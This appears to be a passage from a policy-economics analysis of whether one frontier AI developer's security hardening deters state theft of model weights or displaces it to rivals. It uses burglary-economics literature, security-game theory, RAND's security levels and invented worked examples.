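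Let *x* be a household's spending on precautions and *s*(*x*) the amount stolen if a thief enters, which falls as *x* rises. A thief who puts in effort *e* enters *e* houses and bears a cost of *c*(*e*), which rises faster and faster as he works harder. He therefore chooses *e* to make *e* × *s*(*x*) − *c*(*e*) as large as possible, and stops when the next burglary would cost him as much effort as it brings in. More precautions make him stop sooner. With *t* thieves and *h* households, the chance that a thief enters a given house is

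*p*(*x*) = (*t* ÷ *h*) × *e*(*x*).

Each household wants to minimize its expected losses plus the cost of its precautions. At the best level, one more unit of precautions costs 1 and reduces expected losses by 1. In the table below, a prime marks a quantity's rate of change as *x* rises. These rates are negative, so the minus signs turn them into savings.

| Who chooses | Sum to minimise | Condition at the best *x* |
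|---|---|---|
| One household, hidden precautions | *p* × *s*(*x*) + *x*, with *p* fixed | −*p* × *s*′(*x*) = 1 |
| One household, visible precautions | *p*(*x*, *y*) × *s*(*x*) + *x* | −*p*₁(*x*, *y*) × *s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*, *y*) × *s*′(*x*) = 1 |
| All households together | *p*(*x*) × *s*(*x*) + *x* | −*p*′(*x*) × *s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) × *s*′(*x*) = 1 |

In the second row, *p*(*x*, *y*) is the chance of a break-in at a house with precautions *x* when all other houses have *y*, and *p*₁ is the rate at which that chance changes with the household's own *x*. In equilibrium every household chooses the same level, so *x* equals *y*.

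The theft reduction term, which contains *s*′(*x*), appears in all three conditions. It is the only benefit a household acting alone gets from hidden precautions, whereas households acting together also gain from deterrence. Separate households therefore always spend less on hidden precautions than they would agree on as a group. With visible precautions, a household acting alone also gains from diverting burglars to other homes, while the group gains from deterrence instead. Either effect can be larger, so separate households may spend more or less on visible precautions than is collectively optimal. In Shavell's example, a homeowner who fits bars is almost certain to send burglars elsewhere, but bars on every house would only halve the number of burglaries.

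To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose a burglar steals 10 ÷ (1 + *x*) from a household that spends *x* on precautions, and the chance of a break-in is 0.8 ÷ (1 + *x*) when all households spend *x*. (This follows from Shavell's model if *c*(*e*) is *e*² ÷ 2 and there are eight thieves for every hundred households.) Diversion is weak if a household that spends 0.1 more than its neighbours cuts its own chance of a break-in by 2.5%, and strong if it cuts that chance by 10%.

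| | Precautions | Chance of break-in | Loss per break-in | Total cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, chosen separately | 1.00 | 0.40 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Visible, weak diversion | 1.33 | 0.34 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Chosen together | 1.52 | 0.32 | 3.97 | 2.78 |
| Visible, strong diversion | 2.24 | 0.25 | 3.09 | 3.00 |

When diversion is strong, households suffer the fewest burglaries, but they spend so much competing with their neighbours that they are no better off than with hidden precautions. Weak diversion works quite well because it partly makes up for the deterrence that each household ignores.

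Shavell assumes that thieves make some errors when comparing houses, and observes that diversion grows without limit as the errors shrink. The game with A, B and C is the extreme case with no errors, so A's risk falls to zero as soon as the attacker expects to take less from A than from B.

Shavell's conclusions carry over to AI developers with some changes. In the developers' game, hardening lowers the chance of a successful theft rather than the amount taken. This makes little difference, since Baumann and Friehe (2012), in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, point out that the corresponding term in their burglary model can represent either. The number of targets matters more, because with only a few frontier developers, one of them can affect the general return to theft, as A does when it reduces the state's best payoff from 3.0 to 2.4.

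A state with one operation also differs from Shavell's thieves because it either runs the operation or doesn't, whereas they do a little less burglary whenever it pays a little less. Hardening deters the state only if it makes every target unprofitable. Otherwise, diversion is the stronger effect. Baumann and Friehe prove that when the number of thieves is fixed and everyone can see what each property is worth, potential victims acting separately spend more on protection than is best for them as a group. *The Adversarial Discount* reaches a similar conclusion about cyber-defence, describing organisations as overspending in a zero-sum contest to avoid being the preferred target. van Ypersele and Hotte, in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, go further than Shavell and find that visible protection always harms others.

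If each of the five identical developers would lose the same amount from a theft, the first one to harden saves a tenth of that amount, and the other four together lose a tenth. The group gains nothing, so the first developer's spending is wasted from the group's point of view. This comparison includes only the developers' own losses, so it doesn't show that they spend too much from society's point of view.

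Shavell's measure of social cost fits this problem poorly. He treats theft as a transfer from victim to thief, so the only social costs are precautions and thieves' effort. Society then gains only from deterrence, and its best level of precautions is lower than the one victims would choose together. That may be reasonable for a stolen television, which still works after it is stolen. But a stolen model can harm people who are neither thief nor victim, and a government is unlikely to count a hostile state's gain as a benefit. The better starting point is therefore the victims' collective goal, with the harm to everyone else added to it.

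### When does security divert, and when does it deter?

Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, found that visible security is more likely to divert crime rather than deter it when the property at risk is more valuable and when criminals can more easily find other victims. They also found that spending by one potential victim leads others to spend more, which matters once B and C can respond to A.

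A, B and C can illustrate both conditions. Suppose again that an operation costs 2.5, so that A's hardening deters the state. If all three models become twice as valuable, the state's expected take from B rises from 2.4 to 4.8, and it attacks B instead of giving up. If the models keep their original values and an operation costs 2.0, the state moves from A to B for a gain of 0.4. But if it had already prepared for A and needed to spend another 0.5 to prepare for B, moving would leave it with a loss of 0.1, and it would stop.

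For the theft of AI models, the two conditions may have opposite effects. A frontier model is extremely valuable, which favours displacement. Other developers are easy to identify but probably not easy to switch to, because the state would have to find new people to recruit and study new systems. On balance, displacement seems more likely than deterrence as long as a second developer has a model of nearly the same quality, since the state would give up a great deal by stopping. This is a judgement, because nobody outside an intelligence service can measure how difficult switching would be.

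Studies of ordinary crime show that displacement happens but is often incomplete. Baumann and Friehe report that when manufacturers marked car parts, thefts of marked cars fell and thefts of unmarked cars rose, and that surveillance cameras in the Stockholm subway moved crime to the surrounding area. They also cite Guerette and Bowers's review of many local crime-prevention projects, which found that displacement was the exception. The Netherlands has required burglary-proof doors and windows in new homes since 1999. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, van Ours and Vollaard found that the rule cut the yearly burglary rate in those homes from 1.1% to 0.8%, but they could not say clearly whether older homes nearby became worse off.

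Displacement is also hard to distinguish from weak protection. In *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt estimated that burglary rates in American counties fall only slightly as more homes install alarms. This could mean that alarms deter many burglars but send nearly as many to neighboring homes, or that alarms do little of either. She later used data from home insurers in Illinois to estimate the two effects separately, and found signs of both.

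The clearest case of deterrence is LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets the police find it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* (Mikos, 2006) reports that the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that every three LoJacks prevented about one car theft a year, without simply moving thefts to other cars. Owners received only about a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought one. Thieves had reason to be wary of every car, just as a state would have reason to be wary of every developer if one hardened in secret. But LoJack also made capture much more likely and helped the police close workshops that dismantled stolen cars, and a hidden defence at one AI developer might not have similar effects.

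None of this evidence concerns states. A burglar who finds a house locked may go home or look for other work, while a state that has set up a team to steal a model will probably still want to use the team. So incomplete displacement in burglary is only a weak reason to expect the same from states.

### Does displacement make hardening futile?

Mikos found that writers on the law and economics of crime generally treated precautions as pure waste if they merely moved crime. He objected that they had assumed every victim loses the same amount. Some lose much more than others from what the law counts as the same crime. He called these "eggshell" victims, after the legal term for someone with an unusually fragile skull.

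His main example has a hundred residents and ten burglaries a year. A burglary costs ninety of the residents $10,000 each and the other ten $30,000 each, perhaps because they own things of sentimental value. An alarm costs $1,500 and gives complete protection, and burglars can see a sign for it outside. The ten residents with more to lose each avoid an expected loss of $3,000 by buying one. For the rest, an alarm is worth only $1,000, or about $1,111 once the burglars target only them, so they don't buy it.

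There are still ten burglaries a year, but they now all happen to people who lose $10,000 per burglary. The expected yearly harm falls from $120,000 to $100,000. The alarms cost $15,000 altogether, so the residents as a group are $5,000 better off, even though displacement was complete.

The argument depends on the burglar's gain differing from the victim's loss. A burglar gets nothing extra for a wedding ring's sentimental value. If burglars did earn more from the eggshell victims, protecting those victims might make some burglars give up instead of moving on. Mikos adds that even when criminals do care about the difference between victims, one precaution can deter some criminals and displace others. In another of his examples, two burglars can each rob ten houses. Each burglary costs the first burglar $6,000 and the second $3,000. Twenty houses hold $10,000 each, and the other eighty hold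 $5,000 each. When the twenty richer households protect themselves, the first burglar stops, because $5,000 does not cover his costs, and the second moves to the poorer houses. Total losses fall from $200,000 to $50,000. In the same way, hardening by A might deter a state with expensive operations while another state moved on to B.

The state's chance of success is 0.3 against A before hardening and 0.4 against B, so moving the attack from A to B reduces expected harm only if a theft from B does less than three quarters of the harm of a theft from A. The harm figures in the table are invented, and the harm of a theft from A is set at 10 throughout.

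| Harm from a theft from B | Expected harm before A hardens | Expected harm after A hardens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Displacement is most likely to help when A's model is far more capable than the rest and the feared harm needs that extra capability, such as a cyberattack that A's model could plan and carry out but B's would fail to complete. Hardening A is then worthwhile even if the state succeeds more often against B. The case for hardening A is weaker when both models are capable enough to cause the harm. If either could give criminals the same dangerous help, A's lead in other areas would not reduce the damage from a theft at B, and B's weaker security would make theft more likely to succeed.

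Mikos's argument also depends on who buys protection. In his example, the right people buy alarms unprompted because they bear the extra losses themselves. But a developer mainly considers its own losses, so a large company with a profitable but fairly harmless model might harden more than a small company whose model is very useful for cyberattacks. The state would then switch from stealing the less dangerous model to stealing the more dangerous one.

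He names several other circumstances in which displacement can be wasteful, and each has a counterpart among AI developers:

- **Limited wealth.** Some people who would lose a great deal cannot afford protection. A small developer with a dangerous model may be in the same position.
- **Wrong beliefs about risk.** In the example with a hundred residents, someone who would lose $10,000 but thinks her risk is 30% instead of 10% will buy the alarm, and so pass the burglary to a neighbour who would lose just as much. Developers may find it even harder to estimate their risk, since successful thefts can go unnoticed.
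- **Chain reactions.** One person's alarm may raise the risk for others enough to make them buy one too. This is not always wasteful. In one of his cases, ten residents spend $510 and prevent $600 in expected losses.
- **Subsidies and mandates.** If the police mark property free of charge in one district, burglars may move to another where people lose as much or more.

A government that pays for security at one AI developer can make the same mistake as the police with their free marking. Mikos is sceptical of such programmes because residents know more than officials about their own losses, especially sentimental ones. However, a government that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities could learn more about the public harm from a theft than a developer learns from its own sales. It could then pay for security where a theft would do the most harm, but it would still need to check which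 developer the attacking state would target next.

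## How much does the answer depend on the attacker's budget?

Whether A's hardening raises or lowers the number of thefts depends on how many operations the state can run. The table shows the example for one, two and three operations. In each case A cuts the state's chance of success against it from 0.3 to 0.1, while B and C change nothing.

| Operations | State attacks, before | State attacks, after | Expected thefts | State's expected take |
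|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0.3 → 0.4 | 3.0 → 2.4 |
| 2 | A, B | B, C | 0.7 → 1.1 | 5.4 → 4.5 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 1.4 → 1.2 | 7.5 → 5.5 |

With one or two operations, A's hardening increases the expected number of thefts. The increase is larger with two, because the state moves its operation from A to C, which has the worst security. B is no worse off, since the state was already attacking it. With three operations, the state attacks all three developers both before and after A hardens, so the hardening makes the operation against A fail more often and has no effect on B or C. The state's take falls in every row, as proved earlier, and falls most with three operations.

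### When does an attack move to another developer?

Displacement requires a target that is worth attacking and that the state was leaving alone only because its budget had run out. If the state can run one operation, B and C are both such targets. If it can run two, only C is. If it can run three, there are no such targets, so the attack on A can't be displaced.

The best target that the state leaves alone also determines how much A must improve before the state stops attacking it. With one operation, that target is B, which gives the threshold of 0.24 found earlier. With two, it is C, whose expected take is 2.1, so the state keeps attacking A until its chance of success there falls below 0.21. With three, only perfect security would stop the attack on A.

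The same comparison limits how much A can reduce the state's payoff. Even perfect security at A would reduce it by only 0.6 if the state can run one operation, as before, but by 0.9 with two operations and by the full 3.0 with three.

Displacement doesn't fade gradually as the attacker's budget grows. Suppose the five identical developers from the earlier example each start with a 0.5 chance of losing their model if attacked, and one of them makes a small, visible improvement to its security.

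| Operations | Risk to each of the other four, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The extra risk to the other developers grows with each operation until the state can attack all five, and then it disappears.

These results assume one operation per developer. If the state can attack a developer twice, a team deterred from one developer may move to another that is already under attack. Suppose a state with three teams could make a second, independent attempt on B with the same 40% chance of success. By the earlier calculation for repeat attempts, this would add 0.6 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.44 to the take, more than the 1.0 from attacking the hardened A. The team attacking A would therefore move to B, and the expected number of developers robbed would fall from 1.4 to 1.34 instead of to 1.2. If the second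 attempt's chance of success were below about 28%, perhaps because B had noticed the first, the team would stay with A.

A government deciding whether to support A's hardening will rarely know the state's budget. Suppose it thinks the state has either one team or three. Hardening adds 0.1 thefts in the first case and prevents 0.2 in the second, so it reduces thefts on average if the chance of three teams is above one third. If the government instead thinks the state has either two teams or three, that chance has to be above two thirds.

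### A limit on operations and a price for each one

Suppose instead that the state can run as many operations as it likes but must pay 1.5 for each. Before A hardens, an operation against any of the three developers brings in at least that much, so the state attacks them all and the expected number of thefts is 1.4. After A hardens, an operation there brings in only 1.0, so the state stops attacking A. It still attacks B and C as before, and the expected number of thefts falls to 1.1.

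If the state's budget is unlimited, it compares the expected take from each developer with the price separately, so A's security cannot affect B's risk. The next table shows that this also holds at other prices.

| Price per operation | State attacks, before | State attacks, after | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| 1.5 | A, B, C | B, C | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| 2.2 | A, B | B | 0.7 → 0.4 |
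| 2.5 | A | nobody | 0.3 → 0 |

A limit on the number of operations has a different effect from a fixed price per operation because it works like a price that adjusts when a developer hardens. A state limited to two operations attacks the same developers as a state that faces a price between 2.1 and 2.4, which is too high for C to be worth attacking. When A hardens, the state can use one operation elsewhere. The equivalent price drops to between 1.0 and 2.1, so C becomes a target. Under a fixed price, C would still not be worth attacking.

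A state may face both a price per operation and a limit on the number of operations. With a limit of two operations and a price of 1.5, A's hardening moves an attack to C. If the price is 2.2 instead, C isn't worth attacking, so the state keeps attacking B and leaves the other team idle.

Real costs probably rise with each additional operation, as they do for Shavell's burglars, because a state uses its best-prepared people first. Suppose the first operation costs 1, the second 2.2 and the third 3. The state attacks A and B at first, but only B after A hardens. If the second operation cost 2.0 instead, the state would respond to A's hardening by attacking C as well as B. Small differences in the cost of adding an operation may therefore determine whether hardening deters an attack or displaces it to another developer.

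### Operations of different sizes

Operations against well-protected developers usually take more people. Suppose again that an operation against A needs two teams, while operations against B and C need one each. A's hardening now raises the number of teams needed to three, but a state that commits three still succeeds with probability 0.3.

| Teams | State attacks, before | State attacks, after | Expected thefts | State's expected take |
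|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B, C | B, C | 1.1 → 1.1 | 4.5 → 4.5 |
| 3 | A, B | B, C | 0.7 → 1.1 | 5.4 → 4.5 |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B | 1.4 → 0.7 | 7.5 → 5.4 |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 1.4 → 1.4 | 7.5 → 7.5 |

With three teams, the state shifts from A to C, which is ordinary displacement. With four, the state still attacks A and gets the extra team it needs by giving up C, the least valuable of the three operations. A's spending on security then protects C and does nothing for A. With five teams, the state had one to spare, so the hardening doesn't change which developers it attacks.

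If attacking developer *i* requires *wᵢ* teams and the state has *W* teams, the state wants the set of developers with the largest total of *pᵢ* × *vᵢ* whose *wᵢ* add up to no more than *W*. This is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker packing the most valuable set of items that fits in one bag.

The state's choices jump because operations are all or nothing. Half an operation against A steals nothing, so the state cannot shift its effort a little at a time. Attacking developers in order of take per team doesn't always bring in the most, either. That order is B (2.4), C (2.1), then A (1.5). A state with three teams would attack B and C and leave one team idle, for a total of 4.5, although attacking A and B would bring in 5.4.

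The knapsack problem is hard to solve for long lists, but a dozen developers give only 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. Anyone trying to predict the state's choice will have more trouble getting the inputs right. In this example, a forecaster who was off by one team could predict a rise in thefts when they would actually fall.

### What game theory adds about several attacks at once

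*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) studies an attacker who can strike several targets at once. Korzhyk's doctoral dissertation, *Security Games* (2013), gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2008 Mumbai attacks as the motivation.

In their model, one defender has a number of guards and the attacker has a number of attacks, with at most one of each per target. Payoffs add up over the attacked targets, and unattacked targets affect neither side. The attacker's best response is the same kind of ranking that the state uses for developers. The defender's best response is to rank targets by the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss that a guard prevents, and to guard the highest-ranked ones. The two sides are in a Nash equilibrium when each follows its ranking, given what the other does.

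The method for finding an equilibrium starts with no guards and gradually adds guarding time, adjusting both sides' strategies as it goes. The worked example has four targets, three guards and two attacks. The targets are worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the attacker when unguarded. A guard reduces the value of target 2 to 1 and the value of the others to zero.

With no guards, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2. The first guarding time goes to target 2, where a guard prevents a loss of 2 instead of 1. Once a guard is there a third of the time, the attacker's payoff from target 2 has fallen from 4 to 3, the same as from target 3. Any more guarding would displace the attack, so the method has to spread the attacker's second strike across targets 2 and 3 before it adds more. After several such steps it arrives at this equilibrium:

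| Target | Probability of a guard | Probability of an attack | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

The attacker always strikes Target 2, although it always has a guard, because it is worth slightly more guarded than the other three targets are on average. The same could happen to a developer with excellent security and an exceptional model.

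The method needs at most six steps per target, and the work in each step grows in proportion to the number of targets, so the total work grows roughly with the square of that number. *Additive Security Games* (2022) calls it the first efficient method for this kind of game, but criticizes it for revealing little about why the equilibria look as they do. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr also proved that if there are several equilibria, combining the defender's strategy from any one with the attacker's strategy from any other still gives an equilibrium.

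When the attacker can make several attacks, the defender's best schedule may no longer be the one that minimises the attacker's highest payoff, and it can depend on whether the attacker sees the schedule. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this in *Stackelberg vs. Nash* with one guard, two attacks and three targets.

| | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded |
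|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 5 / 6 | 0 / −2 |
| **Target 2** | 2 / 4 | −9 / −10 |
| **Target 3** | 1 / 3 | 0 / −1 |

The attacker always strikes target 1 and chooses where to make its second attack. An attack on target 2 would do the defender severe harm, and a guard there would hardly reduce it. If the attacker cannot see the schedule, the guard stays at target 1, where it prevents a loss of 2. The attacker expects this and strikes targets 1 and 2, and the defender gets −10.

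If the attacker can see the schedule, the defender does better by splitting the guard's time equally between targets 1 and 2. Target 2 is then worth 3 to the attacker, the same as target 3, and the tie-breaking rule sends the second attack to target 3. The defender's payoff improves to −2. The defender has deliberately moved an attack to the target where it does least damage, which was possible only because the attacker could see the schedule. In the paper's tests on random games with ten targets, the share of games in which the two kinds of schedule conflicted rose most sharply when the number of attacks increased from one to two.

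The best visible schedule is also harder to calculate when the attacker has several attacks. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr showed that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) describes the difficulty as weak, which makes it comparable to that of the knapsack problem and unimportant for a handful of developers. A more serious limit is that one defender controls all the guards in this model, so the defender's best schedule doesn't carry over to a state choosing among several AI developers, though the attacker's ranking does.

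### Which limit binds a state?

The best public estimate of what states can afford comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It sorts operations against AI developers into five operational capacities, based partly on interviews with about thirty experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions. Each figure is the upper end of its category and applies to a single operation.

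| Capacity | People | Time | Money | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups; also disgruntled insiders |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
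| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each capacity has a matching security level. A system at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, and one at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. For level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged that level not yet achievable. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

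Displacement depends most on how often the attacker can run operations. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of capacity 4 a year, but only a handful of capacity 5. There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, so if capacity-4 operations are enough to steal their models, a leading state can probably attack every developer worth attacking, as in the three-operation row of the first table. In that case, a developer that moved from level 3 to level 4 would reduce total theft without making the others much worse off.

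Displacement is a bigger worry once several developers have reached level 4. A state would then need one of its few top-priority operations to have a good chance against any of them. If one developer went on to level 5, the state might redirect its operation from that developer to a rival it had previously ranked too low for one.

A state has other uses for its best teams, so a state with few teams may pass over a developer that isn't worth enough to it, much as it would if each attack cost money. Suppose a state has two teams and could use one to spy on a weapons programme, which would be worth 2.3 to it. It attacks A and B at first. When A hardens, the team freed from A goes to the weapons programme rather than to C, and the expected number of model thefts falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If the team belonged to a unit that could only target AI developers, it would go to C. How an intelligence service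 organises its staff could therefore matter as much as how many staff it has.

Money is probably not the tightest limit for a rich state. A hundred operations of capacity 4 would cost at most $1 billion, and RAND reports that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. RAND also notes that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less than the full cost for one more operation. But North Korea spends an estimated $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so a single operation at the top of capacity 5 could cost more than its entire annual budget for them.

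Other things may run out sooner.

- **Skilled teams.** The same hundred operations would take up to 10,000 people for a year. That looks feasible for a large state, since the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. But few people anywhere have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and training more takes time. In the short run, skill therefore limits the number of top-priority operations, while over a decade it is more like a cost.
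- **Unknown software flaws.** A flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered can be useful against many organisations. Finding it is expensive, but using it again costs little, although each use risks revealing it.
- **Fear of exposure.** Besides exposing agents, a failed operation may damage relations with the victim's government or alert other developers.

Reusable flaws can reverse the usual externality. Suppose the state needs a flaw that costs 6 to find and works against all three developers, and it has no other costs. Before A hardens, the state expects to gain 7.5, so it looks for the flaw. Afterwards it expects to gain only 5.5, so it doesn't look, and A's hardening protects B and C as well. A's hardening has this effect only if the flaw costs between 5.5 and 7.5 to find. If the state already has the flaw, perhaps for use against other targets, the cost of finding it no longer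 matters.

Fear of exposure can limit how many operations a state runs, or it can count against each operation separately. Suppose each operation has an independent 20% chance of exposure, and the state's leaders will accept at most a 40% chance that any operation comes to light. Two operations carry a 36% chance and three carry 49%, so the state stops at two, and if A hardens its defenses, an attack moves to C. If the leaders instead weigh each operation's expected embarrassment against its expected gain, hardening A does not move any attack to another developer.

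This suggests that limits on the number of operations matter mainly at the top of RAND's scale. The conclusion is tentative because the estimate of 100 operations a year covers all of a state's potential targets, and a service busy elsewhere may give AI developers low priority. The estimate is at least plausible, since RAND cites a press report that counted 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011.

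### What cheaper attacks would change

AI seems to be making attacks cheaper. In *The Adversarial Discount*, published in May 2026, James Bono writes that AI tools for attackers have become dramatically cheaper and are now available to every kind of attacker. He argues that work that used to depend on scarce skill now depends more on computing power, which attackers can buy more of. His paper presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure the fall in cost. The spying campaign run through Anthropic's coding agent supports the general idea, but it doesn't show how much labour the hackers saved.

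Cheaper attacks could change three things in the example: the number of operations, the price of each one and the chance of success.

As the state moves down the first table from one operation to two to three, total theft rises from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1.4 even if nobody hardens. A second operation makes the displacement caused by A's hardening worse, because the freed attack now lands on C, but a third removes it. A modest fall in the cost of operations could therefore strengthen the case against hardening one developer alone, while a large fall could reverse it.

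A lower price per operation makes deterrence harder but doesn't cause displacement. At a price of 1.5, A can stop attacks on itself by reducing the state's chance of success below 0.15. At 0.5, A has to reduce that chance below 0.05, so the hardening in the example, which only lowers it to 0.1, no longer deters the state.

A higher chance of success has less effect on the pattern. In Bono's formula, doubling an attacker's potency doubles its odds of success if the defence stays equally effective. In the example, this raises the chances of success against A, B and C from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 to about 0.46, 0.57 and 0.82, and against the hardened A from 0.1 to 0.18. The ranking of the developers doesn't change, so the attacks move exactly as before.

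| Operations | Expected thefts, original odds | Expected thefts, doubled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.7 → 1.1 | 1.03 → 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.4 → 1.2 | 1.86 → 1.58 |

Developers can also use AI, for instance to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. Bono expects this to reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it, because a defender has to repair each weakness without breaking the systems people rely on. He also doubts that better defence will persuade states to give up on valuable targets, and expects them to switch to simpler methods instead. If he is right, the price of an operation rarely deters a state from attacking a frontier developer, and the number of operations it can run matters instead.

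For standard state operations, RAND's figures suggest that leading states may already have enough capacity to attack every frontier developer. If so, cheaper attacks would increase total theft but cause little extra displacement, and hardening one developer would reduce total theft by almost as much as it reduced theft from that developer. The effect on top-priority operations is harder to predict. If AI can replace some of the rarest experts, a state might run dozens of these operations instead of a handful, which would make displacement less important there too. But AI might also shorten the preparation needed for a new target, so a state that could still run only a few of these operations could switch more easily from a hardened developer to another.

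## How much does it depend on what the attacker values?

A's hardening can raise the number of thefts, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what A's model is worth to the state. The table varies that value for a state with one operation and keeps the rest of the running example, so hardening still cuts the state's chance of success against A from 0.3 to 0.1.

| A's valuation | State attacks, before | State attacks, after | Expected thefts | State's expected take |
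|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B | B | 0.4 → 0.4 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| 10 | A | B | 0.3 → 0.4 | 3.0 → 2.4 |
| 20 | A | B | 0.3 → 0.4 | 6.0 → 2.4 |
| 30 | A | A | 0.3 → 0.1 | 9.0 → 3.0 |

The state's best alternative to A is B, which offers an expected payoff of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If the state values A's model at *v*, it attacks A before the hardening when 0.3 × *v* exceeds 2.4, which means *v* is above 8. After the hardening, it attacks A only when 0.1 × *v* exceeds 2.4, which means *v* is above 24. If *v* is below 8, the state wouldn't have attacked A anyway, so the hardening changes nothing. If *v* is between 8 and 24, the attack moves to B. If *v* is above 24, the state keeps attacking A despite a one-in-ten chance of success, and the expected number of thefts falls by two thirds.

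Displacement happens when *v* lies between *T* ÷ (old *p*) and *T* ÷ (new *p*), where *T* is the expected take from the best alternative. Better security widens this range by raising the upper threshold. If A cut the state's chance of success to 0.05, that threshold would rise from 24 to 48. For a state with two operations, the relevant alternative is C, and the thresholds are 7 and 21.

Only the relative values matter here, because doubling all three would double every expected take and leave the ranking alone. A government therefore doesn't need to know what A's model is worth to the state in money. It needs to know whether the state values A's model at less than about 1.3 times B's, at more than four times B's, or somewhere between. If it is unsure, hardening A reduces thefts on average when the chance of a valuation above 24 is more than half the chance of one between 8 and 24. (If operations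 have a cost, the absolute values matter too, since they decide whether any target is worth attacking.)

### When stolen models overlap or complement one another

A state that steals several models may not value them at the sum of their separate values. Suppose it uses only the best model it has stolen, and it attacks all three developers. If the three operations succeed or fail independently, its expected gain before A hardens has three parts:

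1. It steals A's model with probability 0.3 and gains 10, which contributes 3.0.
2. It fails at A but succeeds at B with probability 0.7 × 0.4 and gains 6, which contributes 1.68.
3. It fails at both but succeeds at C with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 and gains 3, which contributes 0.88.

The total is 5.56. After A hardens, the same calculation gives 1.0 + 2.16 + 1.13 = 4.29. The contributions from B and C rise because the state is more likely to need a substitute for A's model.

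A state that needs only one adequate model, and doesn't care which, would look instead at the chance that at least one theft succeeds. Before the hardening, all three operations fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126, so that chance is 0.874. Afterwards, they all fail with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162, so it is 0.838. The hardening cuts the chance of stealing A's model from 0.3 to 0.1, but the state is almost as likely as before to get an adequate model.

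Thefts can also complement one another, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The table compares five kinds of valuation, and in each the state attacks all three developers.

| What the state gains | Before A hardens | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if it steals any model | 8.74 | 8.38 | 4% |
| The value of the best stolen model | 5.56 | 4.29 | 23% |
| The sum of the values | 7.50 | 5.50 | 27% |
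| The sum, plus 10 if it has both A's and B's | 8.70 | 5.90 | 32% |
| 19 if it steals all three, otherwise nothing | 1.60 | 0.53 | 67% |

The more one theft can substitute for another, the less the state loses when A hardens its security. When only the best model counts, a state without A's model still expects to gain 3.66 from B and C, so a theft from A adds 6.34 on average instead of 10. In the last row, the state needs every operation to succeed, so cutting one of the three success probabilities by two thirds cuts its expected gain by two thirds.

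Whether the operations succeed independently now matters, which it did not when the values of the stolen models were added up. Suppose instead that all three developers rely on similar software, so that any attack good enough to succeed at A also succeeds at B and C, and any that succeeds at B also succeeds at C. The chance of at least one theft is then 0.7, the chance of success at C, both before and after A hardens. The expected value of the best stolen model falls from 4.5 to 3.7. This is a smaller drop than with independent operations, because whenever the hardening saves A's model, the state still gets B's.

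Overlapping values also change an earlier result. When values add up and the state can buy any number of operations at a fixed price, hardening A cannot push an attack onto another developer, but it can when only the best stolen model counts. Suppose the price is 1.1 per operation. The state first attacks only A and B, because it would use C's model only if both those operations failed, so adding C would bring in just 0.88. Once A has hardened, an operation there is no longer worth its price, and the state would use C's model whenever the operation against B failed. That failure has probability 0.6, an operation against C succeeds with probability 0.7, and C's model is worth 3, so attacking C now adds 0.6 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.26. The state therefore attacks B and C, and the expected number of thefts rises from 0.7 to 1.1.

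Complementary values have the opposite effect. In the fourth row of the table, suppose each operation costs 3. Before A hardens, attacking both A and B brings in 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 6.6 for a cost of 6. After A hardens, attacking both brings in only 3.8 for the same cost, and attacking B alone brings in 2.4 for a cost of 3. The state therefore attacks neither, so A's spending protects B as well.

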